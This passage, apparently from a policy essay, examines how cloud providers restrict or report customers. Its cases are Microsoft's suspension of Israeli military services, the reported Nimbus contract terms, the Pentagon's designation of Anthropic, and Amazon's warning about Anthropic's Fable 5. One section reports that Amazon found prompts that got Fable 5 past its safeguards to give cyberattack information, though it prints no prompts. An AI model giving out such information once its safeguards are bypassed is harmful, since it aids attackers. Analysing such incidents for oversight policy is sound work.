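Microsoft had looked into its Israeli work before The Guardian's report. In May 2025, after complaints from the public and its own staff, it announced the results of an internal review and an outside firm's investigation. It denied that anyone had used its technology to harm civilians in Gaza, according to Middle East Monitor's *Microsoft confirms AI, cloud services to Israeli Defense Ministry amid Gaza war* (2025). Employees kept protesting, and Microsoft fired five in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud and AI services*.

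The Guardian published its article about the stored phone calls on 6 August. Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August and disabled the services on 25 September. Smith told employees that the supporting evidence included records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft presumably already had those records for billing, but apparently didn't recognise their significance until journalists explained what the storage was for. A provider with complete records of an AI developer's chip-hours could easily miss their significance too.

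Microsoft disabled only certain subscriptions and kept its other contracts with Israel, including cybersecurity work. The suspension may also have come too late. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to store them with Amazon. If so, Microsoft stopped supplying a project it objected to, but the surveillance could continue with another provider.

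### Google, Amazon and the Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government with cloud services under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract reportedly worth $1.2 billion. In October 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described its terms from leaked Finance Ministry documents. According to The Wire, which republished the investigation, the documents included a finalised version of the contract. The contract reportedly barred the companies from restricting how Israel used their products, even if that use broke their terms of service. The Jerusalem Post adds that they could not suspend or revoke Israel's access for such violations.

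Another reported term required the companies to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court made them hand over Israel's data and barred them from disclosing that they had done so. They would give the warning by paying Israel an amount based on the country's telephone code, so 1,000 shekels stood for the United States (+1). A company that could not reveal even the country had to pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours.

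Both companies disputed the report. Google said that its usual terms of service and acceptable use policy governed the contract, and that it would never evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no process for getting around a binding order to keep a request confidential. The replies leave unclear what the signed contract lets the companies do if Israel breaks their rules. EFF wrote to both companies about their human rights commitments, and reported that neither had given a substantive answer by the time Microsoft acted.

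If the leaked documents are accurate, Google and Amazon gave up the power that Microsoft used. The investigation also reported that Microsoft's bid for Nimbus suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. Large customers can therefore make providers compete partly by giving up control.

An AI developer spending billions of dollars a year could reasonably ask for similar protection to avoid losing a training run because of a provider's mistake. Lawmakers who wanted providers to act as checks would have to make such clauses unenforceable when a safety rule required a suspension.

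### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US government tried to use cloud companies' defence business against the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that the company was a "supply chain risk". He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

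Read literally, this order would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop renting machines to Anthropic, because all three are military contractors. Anthropic could hardly have continued without those machines.

The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. The cloud companies read it much the same way. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company's lawyers had concluded that Claude could stay available to every customer except the department, KQ2 reported. Google and Amazon had announced similar decisions by 6 March, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026).

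On 10 March Amazon said that it was helping customers move their defence work from Claude to other models on its cloud, as Lamba (2026), in *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*, reported. Microsoft asked a federal court in San Francisco that day to let it support Anthropic's request for a temporary halt to the designation. In its brief, Microsoft (2026) argued that:

- the department had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given its contractors no time at all
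- contractors would have to rebuild products that contained Claude, which might disrupt military operations
- the government had never publicly taken such a step against an American company
- a pause would give the two sides time to negotiate.

Microsoft disclosed that it had a stake in the case because it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the department. On the underlying dispute, it wrote that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or let machines start a war on their own.

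The US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business with the company, and one of its lawyers had told the court in March that his post announcing the ban had no legal effect, according to S&P Global. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and the judge noted that the department could enforce it by quietly denying contracts to companies that disobeyed.

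That threat affected other businesses. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Anthropic had also challenged a second designation, made under a different law. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work, which is roughly the limit the cloud companies had set in March.

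Amazon, Google and Microsoft carried out the narrow restriction but did not treat the broad one as binding. By keeping Anthropic's machines running, they protected it more than any legal brief could, at some risk to their own defence contracts. They also had strong financial reasons to do so, because all three had invested in Anthropic and were selling its models. The broad ban had no legal basis, so their lawyers could easily argue against it. If Congress had authorised the ban, the companies would probably have obeyed, as carriers usually did when they received a court order.

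The case also shows a gap in oversight of the military. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude or shut the model down once it was in use, so it could not enforce its own restrictions. The department used Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies might have been able to notice a violation, but only by monitoring a government customer's secret work.

### Amazon's warning about Anthropic's model

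In June 2026, a cloud provider warned the US government about a developer's finished model, though not about a training run. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that made Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, give out information about cyberattacks that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, according to Fortune (2026). The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including other developers'.

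Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said that government officials called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic did not comply. That evening the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic said this left it no choice but to disable the models for everyone, and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

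The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a narrow way around the safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw the model and that he refused. It is also unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative, because an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion.

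This is the strongest evidence that a provider will sometimes report a developer it has invested in. But Amazon did not need to be a compute provider to find the flaw, since other users of Fable 5 could have tried the same prompts. Amazon itself did not suspend the model, and Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response. Amazon also develops competing models, so Anthropic had some reason to wonder about its motives.

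The case supports having someone other than the provider decide what to do with a warning, but it also suggests that the decision needs a better procedure. According to Anthropic's source, the company had an hour and a half to respond to a threat that officials would not describe. An independent tester could have checked the flaw before the ban or soon after it.

No provider in these cases stopped or reported a training run because it was dangerous. Amazon gave its warning only after Anthropic had released the model, and the best time to prevent any harm was before the release.

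### Who gets cut off, and what can they do about it?

Providers acted on information from outside sources. Amazon learned about WikiLeaks from the news and a senator's staff, and about Parler from complaints. Microsoft relied on reporting by The Guardian. In all three cases, the conduct was public or became public. A secret training run would normally produce no such public evidence, so a provider would need its own reason to investigate.

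Weaker customers fared worse. WikiLeaks and Parler each lost all service within about a day of the decisive complaint or notice, while Israel's Ministry of Defense lost a few services after seven weeks. Anthropic, which is worth billions of dollars to its suppliers, lost only its defence customers. Part of the difference has a fair explanation, because Amazon could read Parler's posts, whereas Microsoft had promised not to open the ministry's files. Three suspensions are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the expectation that a provider will be stricter with a small customer than with one it depends on.

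Powerful customers may also have better contracts. Parler had agreed to terms that allowed immediate suspension for any breach, while Israel reportedly obtained terms that forbade suspension. The largest AI developers have the bargaining power to ask for terms closer to Israel's, but a startup that rents machines online usually has to accept whatever the provider offers.

A customer also has a better chance of challenging a restriction when the government openly orders it. Anthropic could argue that officials had violated its rights to free speech and a fair process, and a judge examined whether their reasons were genuine. Parler couldn't make a constitutional claim like this against Amazon, because the First Amendment limits the government and not private companies, so it had to rely mainly on its contract, which Amazon had written. The customer may therefore have the least protection against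 a mistake when a provider acts on its own judgment, as an independent check should.

Informal pressure is even harder to challenge. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the gun-rights group sue a New York regulator it accused of coercing insurers into dropping the group. A customer in WikiLeaks' position would have to prove that an official had threatened the provider, not merely persuaded it. Both the official and the provider would have good reason to deny a threat.

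The public record is also badly skewed towards famous customers. Reporters were following Parler, which is the only reason outsiders know that six or more companies turned it away. An unknown startup that cannot get chips may never learn whether the provider thought its project dangerous, disliked its investors or had no capacity left. Providers may have quietly refused reckless AI projects, as well as harmless ones for bad reasons. To find out, a regulator could require providers to record each refusal or suspension on safety grounds, give the customer the reason and publish yearly totals.
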